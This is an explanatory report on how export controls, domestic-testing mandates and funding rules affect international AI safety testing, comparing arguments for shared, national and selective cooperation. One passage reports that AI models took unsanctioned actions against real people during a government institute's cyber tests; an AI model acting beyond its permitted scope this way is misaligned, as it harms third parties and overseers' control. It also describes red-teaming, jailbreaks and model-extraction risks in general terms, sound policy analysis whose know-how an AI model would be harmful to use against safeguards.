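# How research localization requirements affect international collaboration on AI safety science

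## What the rules restrict and what safety researchers share

Research localization means tying research, its funding, its staff or its results to one country's territory, institutions or citizens. Governments have done this for decades with weapons and other sensitive technology, and many now do it with artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety science studies how advanced AI systems fail or cause harm, and how people can prevent it. Some of this work is done jointly by researchers in different countries, who test the same models, attack them to find weaknesses and tell each other about failures. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much localization rules hinder this joint work and whether the protection they provide is worth it.

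*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American tester in Washington who tries to get advice on biological weapons out of an American model, then emails the results to a colleague in Palo Alto, California, who is a British citizen. If the results contain controlled biological information, US law treats the email as an export to the United Kingdom (a "deemed export"), even though it never leaves the United States. Two sets of rules could apply. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and they waive the licence for certain biological information going to allies such as Britain. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, and their exemptions for Britain exclude biological agents,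 so sending the email would require permission.

The rules would not apply to the colleague if she had a green card, because they cover only a "foreign person", broadly someone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person. Without one, she could face other restrictions too. In June 2026 a government order barred one American company from giving its newest models to foreign persons, including its own employees. That September, a White House request would have delayed her access to new models until American officials had tested them, if she had worked for the British government. A grant for her research might also have come with a condition about where her employer is based.

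### Three kinds of rule

A domestic-research mandate is a requirement or official preference that a country's own institutions do the research or testing it funds or regulates. In September, for example, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official gave Politico the reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

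A funding nationality rule makes a grant depend on the location, ownership or affiliation of the applicant or a partner. The simplest example is a grant that only universities in the funding country may hold. By contrast, the Canadian AI Safety Institute funds safety research by both Canadian and international experts through the research organisation CIFAR.

A security restriction limits the sharing of technology, information or access for national security reasons. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to share its Mythos and Fable models with any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's note, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the requirement covered foreign staff whom Anthropic employed in the United States.

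The three kinds of rule differ in whether they restrict who does the work, who gets the money or who may see the technology. Their motives overlap. The official who spoke of American companies also said that the US government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, which is a security reason for preferring domestic testing. *Reconfiguring scientific co-operation in a changing geopolitical environment* (2025), from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, instead sorts policies by purpose into promotion (building up national capability), protection (keeping knowledge from leaking) and projection (steering research ties abroad to serve national interests). Funding nationality rules mostly belong to promotion and security restrictions to protection, while a domestic-research mandate can serve either purpose.

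Protective rules have grown fastest, on the available evidence. Countries reported 250 research-security policies to the OECD (2025), almost ten times as many as in 2018. That figure covers all of science and counts a checklist for universities as one policy. It shows that governments are more concerned about research security than they were, but it doesn't measure how much research the policies prevent.

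The definition excludes two better-known kinds of law. Data-localization laws require companies to keep certain data, often personal records, on servers inside the country, and they affect safety researchers only when a test uses such data. Chip export controls limit who can buy advanced AI hardware, which affects what a foreign laboratory can build or run, but the laboratory can still exchange tests and findings with an American one.

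The distinction between chip controls and research localization has become less clear, though. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how export controls on AI expanded from chips to weights to models. Weights are the trained numbers that define a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A US rule of January 2025, since dropped, was the first to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. The June 2026 order went further by treating use of a model over the internet as an export. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had until then consistently held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A control on access deprives foreign testers of the models they work on, while chip controls do not affect their work and weight controls mostly do not, since few outside testers ever receive weights.

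### The institutes

Much of the cross-border work takes place through AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain set up the first, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in 2023, and the American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute is much larger. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government backing at £360 million, against about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. But it cannot legally make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it relies on developers' goodwill. In November 2024 ten governments formed a network of such institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the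 United States. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. China and India have institutes but do not belong. The members have run joint tests, and in 2026 they completed a first guide to good practice, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

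### What has to cross a border

Joint safety work can require methods, test questions, model access, results and people to move between countries, depending on the activity. *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, from the AI Security Institute, describes an early agreement that covered most of these. The British and American institutes committed to testing models jointly, sharing research insights and model access, and transferring expert staff.

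Evaluation science is the study of how to design, run and interpret structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The Network's guide covers choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), making two evaluations comparable, and capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Comparing scores is difficult. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On another set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74 and 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. Two institutes that exchange only scores therefore learn little. They also need each other's methods, the exact model version and settings, and the margin of error. To repeat a test, they need the questions and, if the model is unreleased, access to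 it.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or permission to train the model further. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data. Deeper access improves the tests but increases the security risk.

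Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses before others do. It depends on people more than evaluation science does, because a good attack on a model's biological safeguards takes someone who knows biology. Bloomfield and colleagues note that many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals from countries such as Canada, Britain and the EU states. Red-teamers also need access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards removed, and have to get their findings back to the developer. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported doing such work voluntarily with the British and American institutes, as Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Sharing the findings is delicate because the prompts a developer needs to fix a weakness also show an attacker how to exploit it.

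Incident exchange is the sharing of information about AI failures, misuse or near misses between countries. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and that it had changed its procedures as a result (MLex, *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026). Any institute running similar tests had reason to want the details. Countries can share such details without moving a model across a border, but they first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and each account has to be precise enough for others to act on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing incident databases draw on news articles and so miss whatever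 companies and governments keep to themselves.

The same paper distinguishes coordination, in which parties agree on goals (as in a ministerial statement) and pursue them independently, from collaboration, in which they do the work together (as in a joint test by two institutes). Localization rules mainly affect collaboration, because two governments can endorse the same testing standard even if each forbids the other's staff to access its models.

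### From published methods to model weights

How much a rule hinders safety science depends on what it restricts, and some of the material is harmless to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by whether the two institutes should pass it to the rest of the Network. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts the contents of biological safety tests by how widely they should circulate. The table combines the two, from least to most sensitive.

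| What is shared | Thurnherr: share with the Network? | Frontier Model Forum: how widely? |
|---|---|---|
| General methods, testing standards, test software, incident definitions | Yes, by default | Public (general methods) |
| Summary results for released models | Case by case | Public, unless they point to an exploitable weakness |
| Detailed methods, including hazardous test questions | Case by case | Trusted networks; private datasets stay private |
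| Unrepaired weaknesses; detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies | Not by default (break-ins) | Private until repaired, or for a set time (weaknesses) |
| Access to unreleased models, and results before release | Not by default; perhaps between close allies | No rating |
| Weights, private training data, secret algorithms | Not by default; perhaps between close allies | Private (training data) |

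Thurnherr puts everything in the last three rows into one tier. Those rows appear here in order of how hard a leak would be to undo. A developer can fix a known weakness and withdraw a tester's access, but it cannot recall copied weights.

Both rankings are expert judgement, and Thurnherr calls hers provisional. They agree closely at the top and bottom, but in the middle there is a dispute over who should receive a working jailbreak, a set of prompts that gets a model past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would share specific weaknesses only with those who need them for a decision, such as the developer and relevant national-security bodies. The Canadian AI Safety Institute would also allow secure transfer to government institutes such as the Network's members. Under the Canadian proposal, a tester in Singapore could learn of a weakness in an American model before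 the developer had fixed it. The Forum's proposal would probably prevent this unless someone decided that her institute had a part in the repair.

The ranking is less precise than the table suggests. Hurel and colleagues warn that access that seems low-risk can still lead to serious harm. For example, someone allowed only to send prompts can send a great many and train a copy of the model on the answers. The table has no row for people, because the sensitivity of a research visit depends on what the hosts let the visitor see and what she remembers afterwards. The bottom rows mostly don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers in any country can test those models together without asking a developer for access, though the models are somewhat behind the best. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models matched, on cyber tasks, closed models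 released four to seven months earlier.

### Stopping, delaying and narrowing

A rule can stop joint work, delay it, or narrow it by limiting who takes part and on which models. The June 2026 order had more than one of these effects within three weeks. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every user in the world, which stopped outside testers' work, including that of Americans. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Joint work could then resume, though only for those people and on that model. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

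As worded, the September request was only to delay British tests until after the American ones. Such a delay takes some time away from the second institute, but if the model is released before that institute's turn, it also rules out a pre-release test there. Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations but not to the British institute. By 11 October Washington had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

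Delay can also narrow collaboration, even if no official intends it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that an export authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their safety tests within weeks. A company in that position can postpone its release, break the law, or leave foreign specialists out of the test. The last option is the easiest, and outsiders would have trouble noticing it. A stop usually comes with an announcement, and a delay leaves dates to compare, but a test run without a British biologist, for example, still produces a finished report that omits any weakness only she would have found.

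## Three views on keeping safety research national

A localization rule might keep a British biologist out of an American safety test. This removes the risk that she leaks what she sees there or that someone steals it from her, but the test also loses her contribution. Much of the argument over research localization is about whether the protection is worth the loss. Almost nobody can measure either, so people also disagree about what a government should do by default.

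Three positions cover most of the debate. Supporters of shared testing think localization damages safety and governments should need a strong reason to require it. Supporters of national control think a state should test new models with its own institutions before sharing them. Supporters of selective cooperation would decide based on the research, the partner and the person. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and several defenders of one concede a good deal to another.

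### Shared testing

The case for shared testing has four premises:

1. Advanced AI models can cause harm outside the country that builds them, so people everywhere have a stake in how well someone tests them.
2. Few people can test such models well, and those few come from many countries.
3. Any single test can be wrong, so a finding becomes reliable only when separate teams have reproduced it.
4. A rule that ties testing to one country removes some of these people and teams, and nobody at home can replace them in the weeks before a release.
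5. Therefore localization leaves models less well tested, and this harms the country that imposes it along with everyone else.

The most systematic support comes from *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024). It compares nine areas of AI policy by how strongly four considerations favour handling each one internationally: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to move to the laxest country, differences in how much governments can do alone, and the cost of incompatible national rules. The benefits of international handling were strong for five areas, including model evaluations and incident monitoring, and lower or mixed for chip distribution, data privacy, data provenance and bias mitigation.

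The four considerations apply to evaluation roughly as follows. If one country tests a model badly, people elsewhere suffer too. If countries test to different standards, a developer can favour the most lenient. Kenya belongs to the International Network but is unlikely to build anything on the scale of Britain's institute. And two institutes with incompatible tests can't build on each other's results. None of the four covers what a state gives away by sharing, so a supporter of national control could accept the whole ranking as evidence of where cooperation would be most useful and still think that sharing gives away too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same four problems but also notes that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to try out different rules, and can mean long negotiations.

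The best evidence so far on expertise is Bloomfield and colleagues' observations about foreign biosecurity specialists. Replication matters because a score on any one set of questions has a wide margin of error. A second team with new questions narrows that margin, and a team with different methods may catch a mistake that more questions would only repeat.

Similar reasoning applies to failures. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries agree on common risk categories, as they did with the international scale that rates the severity of nuclear accidents, and jointly monitor and respond to AI misuse. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has taken up part of this proposal, calling on 30 November for urgent international agreement on guardrails that would include quick incident reporting and checks by independent experts, according to the Prime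 Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Some supporters would include China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, blames American policy for blocking any worldwide set of guardrails, since none can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. The essay mainly criticizes chip controls, but it also predicts that as American developers become more closed and work more closely with Washington, other governments, including allies, will find it harder to tell how advanced American models are. The White House request of September 2026 put Britain in that position, though only for 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

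The record of unofficial American–Chinese contacts is harder to interpret. Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) describes research cooperation that grew while relations between the two governments worsened. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of an AI dialogue since 2019 and published a glossary of each country's definitions. Leading scientists have met five times since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a statement of research priorities in Singapore. Li thinks this work lasted because the risks are shared, no established international body assesses them, and the researchers already knew one another.

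Li's examples show that researchers want to cooperate. Cooperation grew between the two countries with the most reason to stop it, which suggests that hostile policy hinders it less than supporters of shared testing fear. A supporter could reply that meetings, definitions and joint statements do not require access to anyone's model. Most of Li's examples are closer to coordination than to the collaboration that localization rules restrict.

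The argument is weakest on replication. Independent testing requires several testers, but they can all come from one country. The United States has CAISI, its universities and a number of nonprofit evaluators, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri count among the British institute's growing competition. Three American teams could check each other's work without an export licence. One answer is that testers in one country may share funders, a government and blind spots, whereas neither AI superpower created the British institute. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on the June order, adds that independent evaluators have started to lean towards national-security bodies. These are reasons to suspect that foreign testers would find something domestic testers miss, but they don't show that any have.

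### National control

American officials have made the case for national control in orders, letters and remarks to reporters rather than in one worked-out argument. Some British writers reach similar conclusions from a weaker position. Together, their points give the following case:

1. The most capable models are strategic assets. Whoever has one early can use it to find weaknesses in other people's systems or to repair their own.
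2. Repairs take time, and a government owes its first protection to the systems its own citizens depend on.
3. Every additional recipient of an unreleased model, however friendly, adds a chance of a leak or theft before the repairs are done.
4. A government can direct its own institutions and hold them to account, but it can only ask favours of foreign ones, and a country without its own testers depends on those favours.
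5. Therefore a state should test new models with its own institutions first and share them later, on terms that it sets.

The premise about repairs is stronger than critics tend to allow. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament, notes that finding software flaws with AI protects key services only if someone can identify the affected systems and deploy fixes. Attackers also have AI tools. According to a transcript published by committee member Liam Byrne in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A few weeks' head start with a new model could therefore help defenders a lot.

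According to Stan, the White House asked for the head start in September, and the official who explained the request called it the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". An executive order in early June had already asked developers to voluntarily let the government preview their most capable models before any other trusted partner saw them.

Britain's problem is different because it has model testers but few leading developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the firms that develop the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents, and it lists the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in British policy. The committee also wants an international convention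 on AI safety. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, describes the broader aim as preserving Britain's ability to make strategic choices about how it develops and uses AI, and judges that policy has not yet achieved this.

The American and British versions conflict because only one government can test a model first. If every state insisted on going first with its own companies' models, the United States and China would test nearly everything first and other countries would have to wait. The American policy directly causes the British fear of losing access at a foreign government's request.

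That alone is not an objection for an official in Washington, but other countries' reactions might be. RUSI warns that the June measures encourage allies to build their own models and poorer countries to rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. It cites a European Commission package on technological sovereignty, a British industry coalition's plan for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and Singapore's use of Alibaba's Qwen models in its national programme. The European and British plans must have been in preparation before 12 June, so the order at most strengthened the case for them. But if the trend is real, more of the world will use models that American institutes never see before release.

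National control also depends on the quality of national testing, which outsiders have little basis for judging. CAISI is much smaller than its British counterpart. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. The threshold for which models fall under the June executive order is classified. A government has some reason to hide the details of its tests, since a developer or an attacker could exploit them. But anyone who asks allies to accept American testing in place of their own has to give them some way to tell whether it is adequate.

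Finally, officials have sometimes used these premises to justify more than they support. If a government needs time for repairs, this argument gives it a reason to delay foreign testers until the repairs are done, but not to exclude them afterwards or to treat a Canadian employee of the developer as a greater danger than an American one.

### The argument for sovereign assurance

Supporters who make a more constructive case for localization agree that countries should cooperate but dispute the order of the steps involved. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance, the checking of AI systems, as vital to showing that people can trust them. In sovereign assurance, domestic organisations do this checking for the most sensitive uses.

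techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest post from the British technology industry's trade body, argues that control over AI depends less on where the data and computers are than on whether a country can test a system under realistic conditions. A government that can't do this has to rely on the vendor. The post's example is American. In February 2026 the US military faced losing an Anthropic system that it used across its operations. The company thought that current systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the government disagreed. According to the post, the military had no adequate substitute and no independent way to evaluate the system, so the two sides had no shared basis for settling the question.

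Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how a country might build the missing capacity. The government would require domestic assurance for certain uses, especially in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met the requirements, giving departments a list of suppliers. Steady demand would help the firms survive and train people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want Britain's institute to act as an "honest broker" between larger powers on technical questions. Together, these proposals suggest that reserving some work for domestic testers gives a country skills and tools that others want, which it can trade for access instead of depending on goodwill.

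Britain's experience gives this some support, because the money came before much of the cooperation. Since the government set up its institute, ten other countries have created similar organisations, often with British help. Several of them, as well as the American institute, use Inspect, the software that the British institute wrote for running evaluations. On 30 November 2026 Burnham offered the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, and in the exchange with Byrne he called it a "global asset".

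But this is evidence for funding a national institute, not for keeping foreigners out of its work. Inspect spread because it is open source. The institute also developed its skills on American models that the companies had lent voluntarily, so cooperation helped build its capacity as well as benefiting from it. Those skills did not prevent the White House request in September. They may have helped to reverse it, but the published accounts don't establish why Washington did so.

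The argument resembles the old economic case for protecting infant industries and has a similar weakness. Supporters promise that protection will end, or at least loosen, once the protected firms are strong, but by then the firms have customers to lose and a reason to resist the change. Commercial motives are already present. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the government's roadmap puts the potential value of the British assurance industry at nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and techUK's members would presumably win some of the contracts. The argument may still be right, but a sovereign-assurance policy would be more credible if it stated which uses it covered and when foreign testers could join.

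### Selective cooperation

Supporters of selective cooperation think that the other two camps are arguing about categories that are too large. Their case is:

1. The things researchers share, from general testing methods to model weights, differ enormously in what they give away.
2. Partners differ too, as do individuals from the same country, so nationality is a poor guide to whether a particular researcher would leak something.
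3. Whoever controls a model can adjust access to the risk by limiting what a tester can do, vetting her, or having her work in a secure environment.
4. Opening everything would sometimes hand over something dangerous, while excluding people by nationality would often keep out someone harmless and useful.
5. Therefore governments and developers should decide by research area, by partner and by individual.

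Bucknall and colleagues ask in which of four areas of technical safety research even geopolitical rivals could cooperate. Thurnherr sorts information, and to some extent partners, into tiers. RUSI finds reasonable arguments for tiered access, in which experts are vetted according to how much they can reach and some receive versions of a model without its safeguards.

Selective access also has a relatively long history in AI. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with chosen partners, so that people could study the effects of each stage before the next.

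The agreement between Britain and Canada in October 2026 is an example of sorting by partner. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments to focus more on sharing information about the risks and capabilities of advanced models and on good practice in evaluation. Although they are close allies, they promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

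People in the other camps already accept some of this. Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international handling in five of nine areas. The US government soon made exceptions to its June order. Almost everyone will agree that cooperation should be selective if nobody asks which cooperation to allow. The White House could even describe its September request as selective, because Britain would still have received the models, only later. Selective cooperation presumably differs from national control in that an outsider can learn the criteria and meet them.

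RUSI therefore asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone they exclude can do about it. It contrasts the American preview, which has a classified threshold, with the European Union's AI Office, which has published legal powers to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. Still, developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator, and the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Under company schemes, some security researchers with special access to models say they don't understand what kind of access they have or how much they may do with it.

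Sorting also takes time and skilled staff. To decide whether one Canadian biologist may test one model without its safeguards, somebody has to understand the model, the biology and the security risk, and finish before the developer's testing period ends. A rule based on citizenship is cruder, but it has the real advantage that a personnel department can apply it in minutes. In June, however, Anthropic could not apply even this rule to its users at short notice. If careful assessment takes a month, it may shut out the same people as a ban would.

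China is the hardest case for a policy that restricts research according to the partner country. Li, who favours cooperation, acknowledges that China's network of AI safety institutions includes bodies with direct government ties, and that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving independent analysis or an official position. Most Western governments would rank China last on trust. Yet the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects cheap, easily available models, with Chinese open-weight ones prominent among them, to spread quickly around the world. A policy based only on trust would concentrate cooperation among countries like Britain and Canada, which build few of the leading models. It therefore matters a great deal whether some research areas are safe to share even with a rival.

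### Six disputed questions

Part of this disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks that a government owes far more to its own citizens than to anyone else's will accept more localization on the same evidence, and no study will settle that. But the three positions also depend on factual claims, and these six do much of the work:

1. How much does sharing safety research give away? If the methods for testing and securing models also help people to build or attack them, the case for national control becomes much stronger. If most of the work is harmless to share, governments can open most of it without examining each case.

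2. Do export controls keep foreign evaluators out in practice? Exemptions, licences and staff vetting might leave most joint work intact. Alternatively, companies might be unsure of the law and leave foreigners out of tests that it allows.

3. Do testers from a second country find problems that the first country's testers missed, and do they need the model before its release to do so? Shared testing depends heavily on the first half of this question. On the second, RUSI cautions that tests before release are limited in any case and that outsiders can come to value early access as a mark of status.

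4. Do funding rules and domestic-research mandates build lasting capacity, or do they mainly decide who receives the money? Sovereign assurance is persuasive only if the capacity appears, and if it would not have appeared with foreign partners taking part.

5. When rules tighten, do researchers change where they work and with whom they publish? Supporters of shared testing expect a country to lose scarce experts. Li's account suggests that professional ties can survive a good deal of political hostility, though it mostly concerns people who have made cooperation their job.

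6. What stops countries from telling each other about AI incidents? Localization rules are one possibility. Companies' secrecy and the lack of an agreed definition of an incident may matter more, and Britain has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which means that its government may never hear of some failures that it would have been willing to share.

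## How much sharing safety research gives away

The case for national control is strongest if a rival can also use safety research to build better models. For the United States, the rival is China, whose best models are only months behind. An American who shares a test with a Chinese colleague might also be sharing a way to train a more dangerous model. If so, the US government has a reason to restrict the exchange even when the colleague is honest and the test is useful.

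### What a country could lose

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers mostly at universities and policy institutes, ask what a country risks when it works on safety with a rival. The most obvious risk is to its lead in capability. Safety work can improve models everywhere, including improvements the country would rather have kept to itself, and it can help the rival in particular by giving it knowledge or resources it lacked. A project may also expose secrets about something other than AI. For instance, researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to it. Finally, the rival may use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries will run.

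Bucknall and colleagues then rate the risk in four areas of research where cooperation has begun or has prominent advocates. Verification mechanisms are technical means of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means the tools and computers that safety researchers use, including Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Evaluations are tests of AI systems and the methods for running them. The table gives the rating for each area.

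| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

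Protocols are the best suited to sharing because they mostly record what both sides already know. Two governments can agree on which incidents a company should report, or on what its safety plan should contain, without either explaining how to train a model. They can even agree on general standards for protecting model weights while each keeps its own arrangements secret, as countries have long done with cryptography. The main danger is political, because governments and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests and may turn a scientific protocol into a diplomatic compromise.

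Verification mechanisms give away relatively little because it takes less information to check a claim than to find something out. Suppose a Chinese developer declares that it trained a model on a certain dataset. An inspector only has to confirm or refute this, whereas discovering the training data from scratch would require searching through material that the developer may have good reason to hide. The two sides can also agree in advance which claims to check, so neither has to reveal anything else.

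The risk rises when checking involves hardware or visits. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees what kind of security system it has. A country that helps design a checking device could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Evaluations and infrastructure are rated riskier to share, although none of the sixteen ratings is higher than "moderate". A biological or cyber test can contain specialist knowledge that a rival would like to have. Testers also need elicitation techniques to find out the most a model can do, and developers can use the same techniques to improve it. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, made it much better at many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in. A test of a dangerous ability can even help someone trying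 to create that ability, by showing whether they are making progress. A partner could also use shared computers for its own project, though the other partners might notice.

All of this is expert analysis, and nobody counted leaks or tested how much a shared method improved a rival's models. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim to have covered every risk, and they leave the benefits of cooperation in each area to later work, so a low risk rating doesn't show that a project is worth doing. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists and so has an interest in the answer.

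A more serious problem is that the ratings rest on different assumptions for different areas. Verification gets "minimal" for capability partly because partners could avoid its riskier topics. Evaluations get "moderate" for exposing secrets because of biological and cyber tests, but partners could avoid those too and instead test whether a model makes false or biased statements, as Bucknall and colleagues themselves suggest. The ranking therefore compares careful cooperation on verification with less careful cooperation on evaluations, and the gap would narrow if partners chose harmless projects in both. How much sharing gives away may depend as much on the project as on the area.

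The ratings are also about sharing with rivals. Evaluation and red-teaming, the joint work that localization rules restrict most, fall in the riskier half of the table. But a British tester of an American model is unlikely to help Britain overtake the United States. The main remaining risk with an ally is a leak or theft.

### A method that makes a model both safer and more useful

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, argues that many technologies that make AI safer can also make it more capable, so even cooperation on safety could help China compete with the United States.

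One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one in each pair. A second model learns from these choices to score answers. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). This is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and about 88 per cent if A scores two points higher. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that score highly.

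Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Choosing answers that refuse to help with a bomb makes the model safer, while choosing answers that follow instructions and explain things clearly makes it more useful, and developers usually want both. According to RAND, RLHF can teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as it can teach freedom and equality. If an American laboratory showed a Chinese one how to do RLHF better, the result might be safer Chinese models, but the American laboratory would also help a competitor improve its product.

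Other safety work can help a rival less directly. If a test measures whether a model can assist cyberattacks, a developer could use it to train a model to do so. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, and they are especially valuable to Chinese developers, who have limited access to advanced chips. RAND also worries that safer AI encourages people to take more risks. The Chinese military might use AI more widely if it trusted its systems more, and a system that was somewhat safer but still unreliable could then set off a crisis.

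RLHF is no longer worth guarding, since researchers published it years ago and developers everywhere use it. The argument for guarding research applies to methods that American companies have now but have not published. RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of these themselves, but thinks that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up.

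How much sharing a method gives away therefore depends on how soon the rival would have found it anyway. In the British institute's cyber tests, open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If the American lead over China is about the same, sharing a method that saved Chinese developers a month would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, while sharing one they were about to find anyway would use up almost none of it.

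Bucknall and colleagues, two of whom are RAND researchers, agree with RAND on more than their differing conclusions suggest. RAND recommends cooperating on risk management, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and incident reporting, most of which Bucknall and colleagues would call protocols. Both regard cyber evaluations as sensitive. The four areas that Bucknall and colleagues rate don't include RLHF or interpretability, so their low ratings don't rebut RAND's warning about such methods. They mention RLHF only as a safety technique that also improves performance.

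They differ over verification. RAND suggests that avoiding technical subjects altogether may be safer, which would rule out most work on verification mechanisms. This seems too broad. A method for proving how much computing power someone has used is technical, but it does not show anyone how to build a better model. The useful test for a project is whether it would show people how to do that, and being nontechnical is only a rough guide.

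### What American and Chinese researchers already share

Most of the existing cooperation consists of definitions, priorities and warnings. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from both countries agreed on red lines for AI, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed models that deceive people. Participants at a meeting in Venice chose verification as a subject for joint research. In January 2026, Brookings and Tsinghua updated their glossary of AI terms that matter for national security.

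Some of the work is joint writing, such as the Singapore statement of research priorities. Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus describes reports by the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, including one on AI safety as a global public good. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for advanced AI. Private foundations pay for much of this work, which helps it survive changes of government.

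These projects give little away on either RAND's view or that of Bucknall and colleagues. American and Chinese academics also write technical safety papers together. These papers can contain new methods, but anyone can read them once they are published.

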